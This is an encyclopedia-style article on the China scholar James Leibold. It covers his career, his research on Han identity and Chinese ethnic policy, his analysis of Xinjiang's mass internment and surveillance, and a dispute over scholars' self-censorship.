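# James Leibold: career and research on Chinese ethnic policy and Xinjiang

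## Training, La Trobe and the books on Chinese nationalism

James Leibold is a historian and political scientist of modern China who taught at La Trobe University in Melbourne from 2006 to 2026. He studies the politics of ethnicity, race and national identity: how Chinese governments and intellectuals have tried to make one nation out of a population that includes Tibetans, Mongols, Uyghurs and dozens of other peoples. Most readers outside the field know him for his later research on Xinjiang, the region in north-west China that is the homeland of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim, Turkic-speaking people. From 2017 the Chinese authorities held Uyghurs and other Muslims there in camps without trial, and Leibold's work on the subject drew international attention. His research on Xinjiang grew out of the question of who counts as Chinese, which he took up in his first books.

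Leibold studied in the United States, taking a bachelor's degree in East Asian studies at Wittenberg University in 1990, a master's degree at Washington University in 1993 and a second master's, in modern Chinese history, at the University of Southern California in 1996. In 1997 he completed a postgraduate course in Mandarin at the Hopkins-Nanjing Centre, a graduate school run jointly by an American and a Chinese university. He received his doctorate from the University of Southern California in 2003. For most of his doctoral years he held a Boren Fellowship from a US Department of Defense programme for language and security education.

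He also worked outside universities, at the Asia Society's Hong Kong centre (1995–98) and as director of public programming at Asialink, an Australian body that promotes ties with Asia (2002–06). La Trobe hired him as a lecturer in 2006 and made him a senior lecturer in 2009, associate professor in 2016 and professor in 2020. Between 2012 and 2015 he was a visiting professor at Beijing Foreign Studies University, and from 2020 to 2022 he was a senior fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a Canberra think tank. In 2026 he became emeritus professor at La Trobe and a non-resident senior fellow at the Centre for Himalayan Studies of Shiv Nadar University in India. *The Australian* newspaper named him the country's leading researcher in Asian studies and history in 2019 and 2026.

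### Han, minzu and Zhonghua minzu

Nearly everything Leibold has written involves three Chinese terms. One is Han, the name of the majority ethnic category, which makes up over ninety per cent of China's population. In *Critical Han Studies* (2012), Mullaney, Leibold and colleagues put the number of Han at some 1.2 billion, about seventy-six times that of the next largest group, the Zhuang. The Han speak eight large groups of what are called dialects in Chinese usage. The linguist Jerry Norman thought the speech of Beijing was probably as different from that of Chaozhou, in the south, as Italian is from French.

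Minzu entered Chinese around the turn of the twentieth century and can mean nation, race, nationality or ethnic group, depending on the context. The People's Republic assigns every citizen to one of 56 officially recognised minzu, including the Han. The same word is also used in Zhonghua minzu, or "the Chinese nation", the idea that all peoples within China's borders form one national community. Tibetans are thus both a minzu and part of a larger one, and a government that wants to play down the first meaning can do so while still using the same word.

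Mark Elliott, a historian of the Qing, traces the use of Han as an ethnic label to the sixth century, when rulers of nomadic descent applied it to the people of the central plains. Late Qing revolutionaries redefined it strictly by blood to exclude the Manchus, who then ruled the country. The reformer Liang Qichao appears to have coined Zhonghua minzu in 1902. Leibold, in his chapter of *Critical Han Studies*, points out that Liang first used the new term as a synonym for the Han, even though he rejected the revolutionaries' wish to exclude everyone else. The term came to mean all the peoples of China, and much of the later argument was already present in its early overlap with the name of the largest group.

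### Reconfiguring Chinese Nationalism

When the Qing dynasty fell, it left an empire that included Tibet, Xinjiang, Mongolia and Manchuria as well as the Han provinces. The Ottoman empire broke up in the same period, but China lost what is now the state of Mongolia and eventually kept most of the rest. In *Reconfiguring Chinese Nationalism* (2007), Leibold asked how the politicians and scholars of the Republic, which lasted on the mainland until 1949, turned this inheritance into something they could call Chinese.

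Leibold divided the new state's difficulty into two questions. The "frontier question" was how to map, settle and govern thousands of miles of remote border country. The "national question" was how to classify the twenty to forty million people who lived there and describe them as members of the same nation as the Han.

Nationalism made this harder at first. Before 1911 the revolutionaries had rallied support by treating the Manchus as alien occupiers of a Han country. After the dynasty fell, the same argument gave Mongols and Tibetans a reason to leave. The new government therefore proclaimed a "republic of five races", with a stripe on the flag for each. Leibold argued that the peoples of the inland frontier, the "others" inside the border, also did a great deal to shape the idea of the nation. Historians had tended to explain Chinese nationalism by the humiliations that Western powers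 and Japan inflicted, which he did not deny.

The Guomindang (the Nationalists) and the Communists then fought over the country. Leibold found that their approaches to the frontier peoples differed much less than the conventional view holds. On that view, the Guomindang wanted to assimilate these peoples, whereas the Communists, following Lenin, offered them self-determination. In his account, the Guomindang lacked the resolve and resources to impose its will on the border regions, whatever its doctrine. The Communists wrote self-determination into their programme, with Soviet advisers looking on, but kept postponing it because they put revolution and the defence of the territory first.

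He found the same convergence among historians. Scholars close to the Guomindang traced all the peoples of China to a single ancestry, either from the Yellow Emperor, a legendary ruler, or from Peking Man, an early human whose fossils were found near Beijing in the 1920s. Communist historians attacked the idea of a common bloodline and wrote of many origins, but they held that the Han had absorbed countless tribes over the centuries and so had become a miniature of the whole nation. Both accounts supported the same national borders. Jonathan Lipman, a historian of China's Muslims, endorsed Leibold's book and described the common programme as "to make China out of the Qing".

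If this is right, the present leadership's insistence on a single Chinese nation seems less of a break with the party's past than it might otherwise. The Communists recognised more ethnic groups than their rivals did, but Leibold's evidence suggests they were hardly more willing to let any of them secede.

Reviewers mostly welcomed the argument. Elliott, in the *American Historical Review*, thought that Leibold brought "a critical edge" to his sources. Leo Shin, in *China Information*, praised the book's conceptual clarity and thought it had refuted the belief that the Guomindang was the much less accommodating party. But Shin wanted a more systematic account of the administrative and economic obstacles that each party met on the frontier, and he wondered whether the book would have been stronger had Leibold covered what the minorities themselves did. The second point seems more serious.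 Leibold had said openly that he was studying the state's claims, and his evidence is what educated Chinese men wrote. It shows what they asserted about Tibetans and Mongols, but very little about what Tibetans and Mongols thought of those assertions.

### Critical Han Studies

Leibold turned next to the Han, the group that all the others were to join. In April 2008 he, Thomas Mullaney of Stanford University, Stéphane Gros of the French National Centre for Scientific Research and the doctoral student Eric Vanden Bussche held a conference on the Han at Stanford. According to Mullaney and colleagues, more than fifty scholars from eight countries took part. A graduate student who described the event for The China Beat, a blog on China, thought that recent events in and near Tibet showed the subject's importance, but felt that too many participants looked at the Han only through their relations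 with minorities.

The organisers took their model from whiteness studies, an American field in which scholars examine white identity as a racial category with its own history, although most people treat it as the norm. Han identity seemed to work similarly. One Han official told Mette Hansen, a researcher studying Han settlers in minority areas, that the Han "were nothing special" and that minorities had the interesting customs. Yet mainstream Han also grade other groups, seeing the Zhuang as harmless and more or less like themselves, and the Uyghurs as a source of anxiety.

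In the introduction, Mullaney repeats earlier scholars' warnings against taking the comparison too far, and one contributor thought that whiteness studies had gone wrong by treating groups as abstract blocs. Chris Vasantkumar had done fieldwork in Xiahe, a small town in Gansu province where Tibetans, Han and Hui (Chinese-speaking Muslims) live together. Local Han and Tibetans found common ground in distrusting the Hui, and in the process local Han became more aware of how much they differed from Han from the cities. Someone who treats "the Han" as a single dominant group would miss most of this.

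Scholars also disputed what kind of category Han is. Xu Jieshun, a Chinese scholar who contributed a chapter, defends the "snowball theory", which holds that a core people of the second millennium BCE absorbed others over time. He is confident enough of this continuity to put the Han population in 1109 at exactly 104,410,000. The historian Kai-wing Chow argues that the category is little more than a century old. On his account, revolutionaries imagined a Han race into being to set themselves apart from the Manchus, who had mastered Confucian culture and whom the racial science of the day placed in the same "yellow race". Mullaney adds that there are "overseas Chinese" but no "overseas Han", and that the Chinese name for a Chinatown means "Tang People Street". This usage fits a political reading of the category better than an ancient one.

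Leibold looked for a middle ground between these positions in his own chapter, "Searching for Han". He accepted both that the Han category has lasted and that people have meant very different things by it from one period to the next. He drew on the textbooks, essays and scholarly histories in which Chinese intellectuals of the early twentieth century tried to establish where their people came from.

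The sinologist Albert Terrien de Lacouperie had claimed that the Yellow Emperor led his tribe out of Mesopotamia around 2300 BCE. Leading Chinese reformers and revolutionaries adopted the idea because it had scientific authority and placed the Chinese alongside Europeans at the birth of civilisation. As nationalist feeling rose in the late 1920s, scholars found the idea of foreign ancestors embarrassing and looked for native ones, but the archaeological evidence gave them little support. The Swedish geologist Johan Gunnar Andersson saw links between painted pottery from the Yellow River valley and finds in Central Asia, which suggested migration from the west. Chinese archaeologists responded in 1930 by pointing to a distinct black pottery from Shandong, in the east, but later excavations showed that the two cultures were closely related and that the painted pottery was probably older.

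Peking Man, some 500,000 years old, seemed a safer ancestor. Leibold's chapter is most persuasive here, because it shows that writers used the same fossil to support opposite conclusions. The historian Qian Mu cited it in 1940 to argue that mankind had several origins, while Zhang Xuguang cited it in 1942 to argue for a single one. Zhang, who claimed to be neutral, added that the theory of a single origin was good for national unity and that the theory of several origins could lead to ethnic strife. By then Japan had occupied Manchuria, invaded the rest of the country and encouraged secession on the frontier. In 1943 the Guomindang's manifesto, *China's Destiny*, even reclassified the minorities as "lineage branches" of one family.

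Leibold called the making of these identities "one part empiricism, two parts pragmatism". The proportions are his own estimate, and some evidence in the chapter shows that politics influenced the scholarship without dictating all of it. A year after the manifesto appeared, the anthropologist Rui Yifu was still counting the branches of the nation, and reached sixty-six. Most Chinese natural scientists also declined to claim Peking Man as an ancestor, following foreign colleagues who thought its line had died out.

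### Han nationalism on the Chinese internet

All of this evidence came from professors and politicians, but on the internet Leibold could read people who were neither. In October 2008 a man named Huang Haiqing slapped Yan Chongnian, a well-known historian of the Manchus, at a book signing in Wuxi because he thought Yan was far too kind to the Qing. Huang then explained himself online under the name "Great Wind of Han". Leibold (2010), in *More Than a Category*, used the incident to introduce the forums where Huang had admirers, mainly Hanwang ("Han network"), Hanzu wang and the large general forum Tianya. He read their threads, Hanwang's constitution and a history of the site, along with press reports on the Hanfu movement, whose followers wear what they regard as the traditional dress of the Han.

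He found an informal group of young, urban people, outside the elite, who used the old name Han to reject the Communist Party's official multiculturalism. They wanted pride in a Han race that excluded the minorities. Some posts were about ancestry. One was titled "The imperial Han race is a relatively pure race", and users shared articles from genetics journals in support. Others warned of a movement for "Manchu independence", or looked for Manchus in state television. These writers targeted fellow citizens and the state's own policy, which did not fit the usual picture of Chinese nationalism, in which the state or its intellectuals stir up feeling against foreigners.

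It is much harder to say how many people thought like this. By Hanwang's own statistics, Huang's account of the slap had drawn over 34 million views by March 2010. In an online poll with more than 2.5 million votes, 43.8 per cent agreed that Yan had deserved it, while 48.7 per cent opposed the slapping but thought people should be free to express their views. Neither figure measures Chinese opinion, since the forum counted its own traffic and the poll's voters chose to take part, but they do show that the subject had an audience well beyond the forum's regular users.

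Part of the resentment concerned practical matters such as college admission. In his conference paper *The Chongqing Incident* (2010), Leibold described the uproar after 31 Han students in Chongqing changed their registered ethnicity to gain twenty extra points in the national college entrance examination. Such preferences became a main theme of the policy study he published in 2013. He also wrote about a less concrete fear in a short post for The China Beat (2010). Some Han readers of *Wolf Totem*, a Han author's admiring novel of the Mongolian steppe, had suggested that the Han might face genocide again.

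*Blogging Alone* (2011) sets out Leibold's reasons for doubting that the internet would open up Chinese politics, which many observers at the time expected. The title plays on *Bowling Alone*, Robert Putnam's book on the decline of American community life. Leibold drew on survey data, his own observation of online behaviour and comparisons with other countries. He thought research on the Chinese internet had focused on censors and the people who evaded them, and had neglected what users mostly did. As elsewhere, users produced shallow entertainment and harmful misinformation, and gathered in "interest-based ghettos" with people who shared their tastes.

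Leibold's argument does not depend on censorship. If users sort themselves into like-minded groups, lifting controls would not by itself lead the public to deliberate, and Hanwang is an example of what might develop instead. He wanted these habits considered alongside the internet's potential for civic activism, so the article is better read as a correction to the optimists than as a forecast. He returned to the forums' politics in "Han cybernationalism and state territorialization in the PRC", which won *China Information*'s prize for the best article of 2016.

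The movement he described has since grown more visible. In *Han Ethnonationalism in China*, Li (2026) examined 109 posts from late 2025 and early 2026, along with six group chats and two private forums. The hostility to the Manchus was already present in 2010, including the belief that they secretly run the government. Newer elements include symbols that adherents borrow from the Western far right and, in the most closed groups, instructions for making explosives. Li gathered this material by following the movement's own recruitment links, a method that works well for finding its radical wing but not for judging its size. Li knows of no attack by its members. The party has nevertheless noticed the movement, and in December 2025 the propaganda department of Zhejiang province published a commentary against attempts to use history to deny that China is a unified multi-ethnic country.

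## The debate over ethnic policy and the turn to mass internment

In 2008 violence in Lhasa spread to other Tibetan areas and killed scores of people. In July 2009 a riot against Han residents in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed nearly two hundred people, and vigilantes then attacked Uyghurs. Chinese scholars and officials began to ask in public whether the state's ethnic policy had failed. Leibold, who had studied how politicians of the Republic handled the same question, followed the debate. In 2012, while living in Beijing, he wrote two short articles about it for readers abroad because he thought few people in the West were paying attention to it.

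### The melting pot and the hors d'oeuvres plate

China had taken much of the disputed system from the Soviet Union. As Leibold (2012) explained in the magazine The Diplomat, the constitution makes every minzu equal, and the Law on Regional Ethnic Autonomy promises to protect each minority's culture and development. Minorities also receive preferences in education, employment, the courts and family planning. Western critics had long called this autonomy a sham, while a growing number of people inside China complained that minorities had too much of it.

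Ma Rong, a Hui sociologist at Peking University, had made this case for about a decade. He believed that the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia had broken up along ethnic lines that their own institutions had drawn, and that China had copied those institutions. According to *The Case of the Missing Indigene* (Elliott 2015), Ma wanted to "de-politicize" ethnicity. People could keep their customs, but the state would stop assigning them minority status, and stronger courts would protect them as citizens.

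The most detailed plan came in 2011 from Hu Angang, director of an influential think tank at Tsinghua University, and his colleague Hu Lianhe, a counter-terrorism specialist. They called it a "second generation" of ethnic policies. Leibold (2012) set out their reasoning in *Toward A Second Generation of Ethnic Policies?*. The two men compared the Soviet model to a plate of hors d'oeuvres, with each group in its own place, and preferred the "melting pot" they saw in the United States, India and Brazil. Under their plan, the state would remove ethnicity from identity cards and application forms, redraw administrative boundaries and base aid on poverty. It would also promote Mandarin, mixed schools and intermarriage. Zhu Weiqun, a senior official in the United Front Work Department, the party body that handles relations with minorities, endorsed some of these ideas in early 2012.

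Hao Shiyuan, a Mongol scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, replied with four essays totaling more than 50,000 characters. He argued that identical treatment would not make unequal groups equal, and that the constitution promised "genuine" equality. Leibold thought Hao showed quite effectively that the United States, India and Brazil still had serious ethnic problems. Hao also gave extensive evidence that ethnicity had not brought down the Soviet Union. Ma Ping, a Hui scholar, warned that talk of blending could itself cause unrest. The officials who ran the existing system had a material interest in defending it, and the Tibetan writer Woeser remarked that they were all "eating minzu rice".

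Elliott thought that participants throughout the debate compared China's minorities with immigrants in Western democracies, when indigenous peoples would have been a better comparison. The difference matters to arguments about assimilation because Tibetans and Uyghurs did not immigrate to China.

In 2012, Leibold was more open to the reformers than his later work might suggest. He wrote in *Toward A Second Generation of Ethnic Policies?* that their proposals deserved careful study, and wondered whether Uyghurs and Tibetans might find more room in a society that treated everyone simply as a citizen. He also warned that even a small change in Tibet or Xinjiang would probably increase conflict in the short term.

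### The forecast of 2013

In *Ethnic Policy in China: Is Reform Inevitable?* (2013), Leibold reviewed five years of commentary by Chinese public intellectuals and party officials. He found an emerging consensus for reforms that would strengthen national integration at the expense of minority rights and autonomy. But he thought radical steps, such as ending regional autonomy or minority preferences, were unlikely in the short to medium term. He expected small but significant changes in rhetoric and emphasis as part of stability maintenance (weiwen), the party-state's term for policing, monitoring and other work to prevent unrest.

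Elliott called the study a valuable review and quoted its judgement that the second-generation programme "would likely require the collapse" of the party and the political system. But his own account of the debate suggests that the word "consensus" is a little strong. He found that Ma's ideas had won little popular support, that most party spokesmen opposed a fundamental change, and that minority scholars mostly voiced their fears off the record. A survey of published commentary would tend to miss those fears.

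Xi Jinping, who became party leader in November 2012, tried to end the argument at a conference in September 2014. He told officials to stop suggesting that the system of autonomy should be abolished, but he also endorsed "ethnic mingling", one of the reformers' main themes. Both camps claimed victory. In *China's Ethnic Policy Under Xi Jinping* (2015), written for the newsletter China Brief, Leibold concluded that Xi "lacks both the authority and the political capital" to push through the assimilation he wanted. Leibold saw the ethnic affairs bureaucracy, the allies of the former leader Hu Jintao and the liberal reputation of Xi's father as obstacles, and thought the result was paralysis.

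### From village work teams to camps

Less than two years after that article, the authorities in Xinjiang began to detain Uyghurs on a massive scale. Leibold argued in *The Spectre of Insecurity* (2019) that this happened because party leaders had an irrational fear of instability and of the country's break-up, and had lost faith in accommodating minorities.

The account starts with Zhang Chunxian, who took over as Xinjiang's party secretary after the Ürümqi riots. He promised money from Beijing for rapid growth alongside more policing. As officials moved further into Uyghur society, resistance grew, and militants launched scores of mostly uncoordinated attacks on police and government offices. In October 2013 a Uyghur man drove a car loaded with petrol along the Gate of Heavenly Peace in Beijing, killing two civilians and injuring forty. That December Xi announced a new "strategic plan"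 for Xinjiang that put stability before growth.

In February 2014 Zhang announced that 200,000 party cadres would go to live in villages over the next three years. Their official task was to improve people's lives, but their superiors also told them to collect intelligence. After Xi declared a nationwide campaign against terrorism in April, the teams visited every household to look for people with "radical" or deviant views and re-educate them.

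Leibold found two local reports that show how limited this work still was. Officials in the city of Turpan singled out 3,152 people and by August 2014 had declared 3,087 of them transformed. Officials in Yining county had picked out 2,435 people by October and claimed to have reformed nearly 2,400 by the end of the year. In both places, the people targeted made up about one per cent of local Uyghurs. Most of the work consisted of individual sessions outside the farming season, although Yining was also trying out group courses of seven to twenty days. The success rates, about 98 per cent in each case, are doubtful because local officials were reporting on their own work. The numbers of people targeted are more credible, and they matter more to the argument that the work was still limited.

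Other officials thought the problem was far larger. In 2015 the party secretary of Xinjiang's justice department said that extremism had infected thirty per cent of people in southern villages. The sociologist Li Xiaoxia put the figure at twenty per cent the following year. These numbers are poor evidence about extremism, but they show that influential people were already thinking about targeting a much larger group. In September 2015 attackers killed fifty Han miners in Aksu prefecture, and pressure for a new approach increased.

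Chen Quanguo replaced Zhang in August 2016, after five years in Tibet. He declared stability the single goal of all officials, ordered a large expansion of the police and set out a five-year plan to reach "comprehensive stability". After three Uyghurs killed five civilians near Hotan on 14 February 2017, the justice department ordered centres for "concentrated transformation through education" across southern Xinjiang. Officials sent thousands of people to these centres in March and April. The party now described religious extremism as a tumour or a plague, and the camps as free hospital treatment.

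Leibold relied on Adrian Zenz, a researcher with whom he had written about Xinjiang's security forces, for the scale of the detentions. Zenz estimated that the state had detained more than ten per cent of Uyghur adults, or about one million people, in up to 1,200 camps. The estimate is not directly comparable with the figures from Turpan and Yining, which cover only those two localities and give a share of all Uyghurs, not just adults. Most of the people in those figures also went home after a talk, whereas Zenz was counting people held in camps, so the change was considerably greater than a rise from one per cent to ten would suggest.

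Leibold's 2013 forecast was right about the law, since the party did not abolish regional autonomy, but it was wrong about what would happen to people. He had focused on whether the formal policies that reformers wanted to repeal would change radically, and the party left those in place while it detained people outside the law. His 2015 article contained a better clue, because he wrote there that paralysis over ethnic policy gave security officials more freedom to act.

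Hu Lianhe, the second-generation proposal's junior author, links the debate to the camps more directly. He had become deputy head of the United Front Work Department's Xinjiang bureau, and in August 2018 he confirmed to a United Nations committee that the facilities existed and described them as centres for vocational education.

### Reading a closed system

Leibold called decision-making in Beijing "often a black box". He closely read speeches, local government reports, official notices and state media, and used them to build "a reasonably coherent and plausible narrative". This method works best where officials wrote down what they did, as in Turpan and Yining, and less well for what the leaders decided among themselves.

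Leibold usually marked his inferences with words such as "likely" and "apparently". Chen attended a national security meeting in Beijing shortly after the Hotan attack, and Leibold wrote that Xi "likely" discussed and approved the new strategy there. The timing fits, but he had no record of the conversation. He also thought that foreign criticism of the camps was "likely" a topic at the leaders' summer retreat in Beidaihe in August 2018. His source for Xi's difficulties there was Boxun, an overseas Chinese news site, which is much weaker evidence than an official document. He wrote that local officials "apparently" received quotas and lists of suspicious behaviour, such as abstaining from alcohol or buying dumbbells for no obvious reason. He cited a December 2014 news report as an example of the lists and noted that they varied by place and over time.

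In November 2019, Austin Ramzy and Chris Buckley of *The New York Times* reported on more than 400 pages of leaked internal documents, now known as the Xinjiang Papers. They included secret speeches from 2014 in which Xi told officials to show "absolutely no mercy" in the struggle against terrorism and separatism, compared extremism to a contagious virus, and dwelt on the collapse of the Soviet Union. The speeches supported Leibold's view that Xi had personally driven the harder line and that fear of disintegration motivated it. The documents also supported his view that Chen's arrival was a turning point, since detentions grew rapidly afterward and Chen told officials to "round up everyone who should be rounded up".

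The speeches of 2014 cannot show what Xi approved in February 2017, and the leak did not establish what the leaders discussed at Beidaihe. The leak did reveal that Wang Yongzhi, a county party secretary, had released more than 7,000 detainees and lost his post, which official sources had largely hidden. Leibold had read many denunciations of "two-faced" officials, but he could tell little from them about who had really resisted.

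The leak gave less support to Leibold's 2015 article, which judged Xi too weak to reshape ethnic policy. Xi had already issued these instructions when Leibold made that judgment. Leibold did recognise Xi's influence over the security forces, but underestimated how much Xi could do with it. In February 2021, however, he told a student interviewer that Xi had given Chen "a blank check" (Verjee, 2021, *James Leibold on China's Assimilationist Turn in Xi Jinping's China*).

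Chinese officials rejected the documents in different terms. A foreign ministry spokesman accused the newspaper of "clumsy patchwork and distortion", a charge that could apply even if the documents were genuine. A spokesperson for the Xinjiang government called the report "completely fabricated".

Leibold also predicted in 2019 that mass internment would last, which was partly right. According to Newsday (2026), the short-term camps are said to have closed in 2019, but thousands of Uyghurs ended up in prison.

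### The textbook, Tibet and the unity law

In 2020, officials in Inner Mongolia moved to replace Mongolian with Chinese as a language of instruction in schools. Leibold responded with an essay in Made in China Journal, "China's Second-generation Ethnic Policies Are Already Here". The title in effect revised the forecast he had made seven years earlier.

The party gave the new policy its fullest justification in a compulsory university textbook published in February 2024. Xinhua's *New textbook on community for Chinese nation published* (2024) described the book as a way to guide students towards a correct understanding of the nation. Leibold (2024), in *New Textbook Reveals Xi Jinping's Doctrine of Han-centric Nation-Building*, saw it as a retreat from the party's earlier multiculturalism. According to the textbook, preferences for minorities had "solidified ethnic differences", and the party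 had spent too long "managing the stomach" and not enough "managing the brain". Autonomy once meant that minorities were masters of their own house, but the textbook makes all ethnic groups joint masters of it.

Much of the history in the textbook was familiar to Leibold from his early work. The textbook traces the nation back some two million years and adopts the snowball theory of its growth. Although it criticises the racism of the Guomindang, Leibold found its argument remarkably similar to that of the 1943 manifesto *China's Destiny*. He counted 65 uses of the word "blood" in the textbook. His translation makes the racial theme more prominent by rendering Zhonghua minzu as "Zhonghua race" instead of the official "Chinese nation". He defended the choice in a note on the many meanings of minzu, and the repeated references to bloodlines give it some support. His claim that the textbook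 makes the autonomy law "null and void" is political criticism, since the law had not been repealed.

Leibold also acknowledged there that the change had taken Xi more than a decade, against strong opposition from both minority and Han officials. This partly explains why Leibold had expected it to be slow.

His other 2024 essay, *The Tibet-Aid Project and Settler Colonialism in China's Borderlands*, examined the settlement of Tibet. Under the Tibet-Aid Project, which began in 1994, inland provinces and state firms send officials, teachers and doctors to the region. The essay reports that the first group, in 1995, had 622 cadres and the tenth had 2,114. Nearly three-quarters of the more than 12,000 sent so far went under Xi. The 2020 census counted 443,370 Han in the Tibetan Autonomous Region, excluding soldiers. They made up 12.2 per cent of the population, and their number had grown by 81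 per cent in ten years.

Leibold described all this as settler colonialism, in which newcomers take over a homeland and displace its people. This is close to the indigenous perspective that Elliott had found missing from the earlier debate. The evidence on whether the settlers stay is mixed. Cadres serve terms of up to three years, and Tibetans call them "migratory birds". Many long-term Han residents divide their time between Tibet and lower-lying cities. But nearly sixty per cent of the students who accept a free degree in return for five years' work in Tibet remain afterwards. Leibold also writes that most Han in Tibet today descend from former aid cadres, but the survey he cites does not establish this. It covered some 300 retirees, 49 per cent of whom had a parent who had worked there.

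In *Forged souls, broken lives* (2025), an essay on what party officials call "soul-casting", he treated education as central to the same project. Children in Xinjiang now start school at age four and are taught in Mandarin from standardised textbooks. The state often places Uyghur and other minority children in boarding schools, and he argued that separating them from their families makes them easier to mould. Leibold sees this schooling as serving the same purpose for children as the camps did for adults who had missed a patriotic education.

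On 12 March 2026 the National People's Congress passed a Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress. It took effect on 1 July, according to *The Limits of China's New Ethnic Unity Law under International Law*. Pan Yue, the official behind the textbook, had lost his post as head of the ethnic affairs commission before the law passed, so the policy evidently did not depend on him. The law requires schools to teach in Mandarin from before kindergarten to the end of high school, and lets the authorities prosecute people abroad who harm "ethnic unity". Leibold told Newsday that it put "a death nail in the party's original promise of meaningful autonomy". Hanengbi Ayisa, a delegate from Xinjiang, said unity among the region's ethnic groups was being maintained very well.

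In *New Law Engineers Unity* (2026), Leibold was struck most by how the new law is to be implemented. It requires parents to teach their children to identify with the party and the nation. Local governments must include ethnic unity in their budgets and annual targets, and consider it when they promote officials. The autonomy law remains in force, as Leibold predicted in 2013, but experts expect the new law to take priority in practice.

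He concluded that only a nervous nation needs to manufacture a national consciousness, repeating his 2019 argument about fear. This is not fully convincing as stated, because he accepts in the same article that all modern states practise some nation-building, and many do so through schools and museums without signs of panic. The law's security provisions support his view better, since they require officials to monitor ethnic affairs for "risks and hidden dangers".

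## The surveillance research and the dispute over self-censorship

About a decade before the unity law, officials in Xinjiang were looking for hidden dangers in people's homes, phones and daily habits. "Surveillance in China's Xinjiang Region" (2019), Leibold's article in the *Journal of Contemporary China*, examines these searches. He had written it for a different journal, and the reasons it did not appear there led to a public dispute over how scholars of China respond to pressure from Beijing.

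### The abandoned special issue

The article grew out of a symposium at La Trobe in December 2016. In early 2018, Leibold and other scholars pitched a special issue to *The China Quarterly*, a leading journal in the field. In his own paper, Leibold argued that state surveillance in Xinjiang worked against the aims of the Belt and Road Initiative, Xi's programme of trade and infrastructure links. The programme's land route to Central Asia and Europe runs through the region.

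He and Adrian Zenz had already presented some of the evidence in *Chen Quanguo*, published in China Brief in September 2017. They reported that new checkpoints had nearly doubled travel times. The authorities were sending Uyghurs back to home districts with little work, and businesses had to pay for guards, alarms and metal detectors. Private investment in fixed assets fell by 22 per cent in 2016. The direct costs are plausible, but the fall in investment is weaker evidence against Chen's policies because he took over only in August of that year. Output per head had already dropped in 2015. Security measures under his predecessor may have contributed to the downturn, but so may the fall in the price of oil, which Xinjiang produces.

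Two contributors, Matthew Erie of Oxford and the Zurich anthropologist Agnieszka Joniak-Lüthi, withdrew before the final submission, and the group then abandoned the issue. About a month later, Leibold told the *South China Morning Post* that his colleagues had feared for their visas, according to Siu's article *What's the 'dirty secret' of Western academics who self-censor work on China?* "It was self-censorship," he said. No Chinese official had warned any of them, but they knew of scholars whom Beijing had refused visas, and Beijing had earlier ordered the *Quarterly* to block articles on subjects such as the Tiananmen crackdown.

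The three later published a joint account, the Asian Studies Association of Australia's *Censorship and Sinology in the Era of Chinese Neo-Authoritarianism*, to correct what they called speculation and inaccuracies. It gives different reasons for the withdrawal, which do not include visas. According to the account, some papers duplicated one another, the issue did not hold together well, publication might have endangered research participants and collaborators, and a disciplinary journal seemed more suitable than one devoted to China. Leibold admitted that he had been upset about the time he had wasted and had failed to understand the other two.

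Neither version settles the matter. Leibold spoke soon after the event, but he was describing other people's motives. Erie and Joniak-Lüthi knew their own motives, but the joint text followed weeks of discussion among three people with reputations to protect, and its list of reasons is not presented as complete. Erie and Joniak-Lüthi's later publications are probably a better guide. In April 2019 Erie published an article on Islamophobia and sharia in China, and that December Joniak-Lüthi published one on infrastructure and environmental damage in Xinjiang. Scholars who cared mainly about their visas would probably not have chosen these subjects. They may still have thought it safer to publish alone than in a collection on sensitive topics, and the joint account does not rule that out.

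They continued to disagree about what self-censorship is, although all three accepted a general definition of it as controlling what one says and does to avoid negative repercussions. That definition does not specify who would suffer the repercussions. It covers both a scholar who drops a paper to keep a visa and one who drops it to keep an informant out of prison, although few people would judge them alike.

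Leibold held that scholars have a duty to investigate the darker parts of the party-state and to publish what they find well beyond academic journals. He acknowledged that this was easier for him because he had a permanent post and no family in China, and relied on published documents. Erie and Joniak-Lüthi, who did long-term fieldwork, gave priority to their duty of care to the people they studied. Erie had cut short research in China because surveillance put those people at risk. Joniak-Lüthi had moved her main field site to eastern Kyrgyzstan in 2018, after the authorities jailed or harassed Uyghur and Han collaborators in Xinjiang. Her own presence had also brought the police to her participants.

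There is also disagreement about how common such problems are. The joint account quotes the journalist Isaac Stone Fish, who wrote of "an epidemic of self-censorship" among China scholars. It contrasts this with a survey of more than 500 China scholars by Sheena Greitens and Rory Truex, who concluded that repressive research experiences were "a rare but real phenomenon". The two claims could both be true, because a scholar who avoids every sensitive subject may never have such an experience.

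### Sorting, coercion and inducement

The published article is subtitled "Ethnic sorting, coercion, and inducement". Ethnic sorting is close to what surveillance researchers call social sorting. In a 2021 essay for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), Michael Clarke explained social sorting as identifying people and ordering them to "put them in their place" within institutions. A state can then attach penalties or restrictions to each category.

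Leibold's research with Zenz gives examples of all three. They wrote a long paper on Xinjiang's police, and Zenz submitted excerpts from it as written testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives (Zenz 2018, *China's Repression and Internment of Uyghurs*). Police sorted people by ethnicity on the street. An academic who visited in April 2018 saw them checking the phones and identity cards of Uyghur pedestrians and drivers in the Uyghur neighbourhoods of Ürümqi, Turpan and Kashgar. Uyghurs from southern villages also had trouble getting permits to live or work in cities.

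The officers making these checks were often Uyghurs, and their jobs involved both inducement and coercion. In 2017 assistant police posts paid about 4,700 yuan a month on average, well above the 3,133 yuan typical of small private employers in Xinjiang in 2015. Most required only a middle or high school education. Police pay in Uyghur-majority areas was similar to that elsewhere, although incomes in the rural south were far lower. The jobs also offered a way out of the village and, some recruits hoped, protection from persecution.

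Several of the authors' sources said that superiors threatened to detain minority officers in a re-education camp if they tried to resign. One assistant policeman in Kizilsu, a Kyrgyz area in the south-west, described such a threat on a legal advice website. These reports are few and mostly second-hand, so they cannot establish how common such threats were, but they suggest that high pay alone does not fully explain why people stayed.

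The authorities also needed these recruits to make their technology work. Officials used "grid management", which divides a city into small zones and assigns staff to watch each one with the help of cameras and databases. Ürümqi had 6,281 such grids, and an estimated 86,000 people helped run them. By 2016 the city also had more than 160,000 security cameras and 1,000 staff to monitor them around the clock. Even if all the staff had worked at once, each would have had to watch about 160 cameras.

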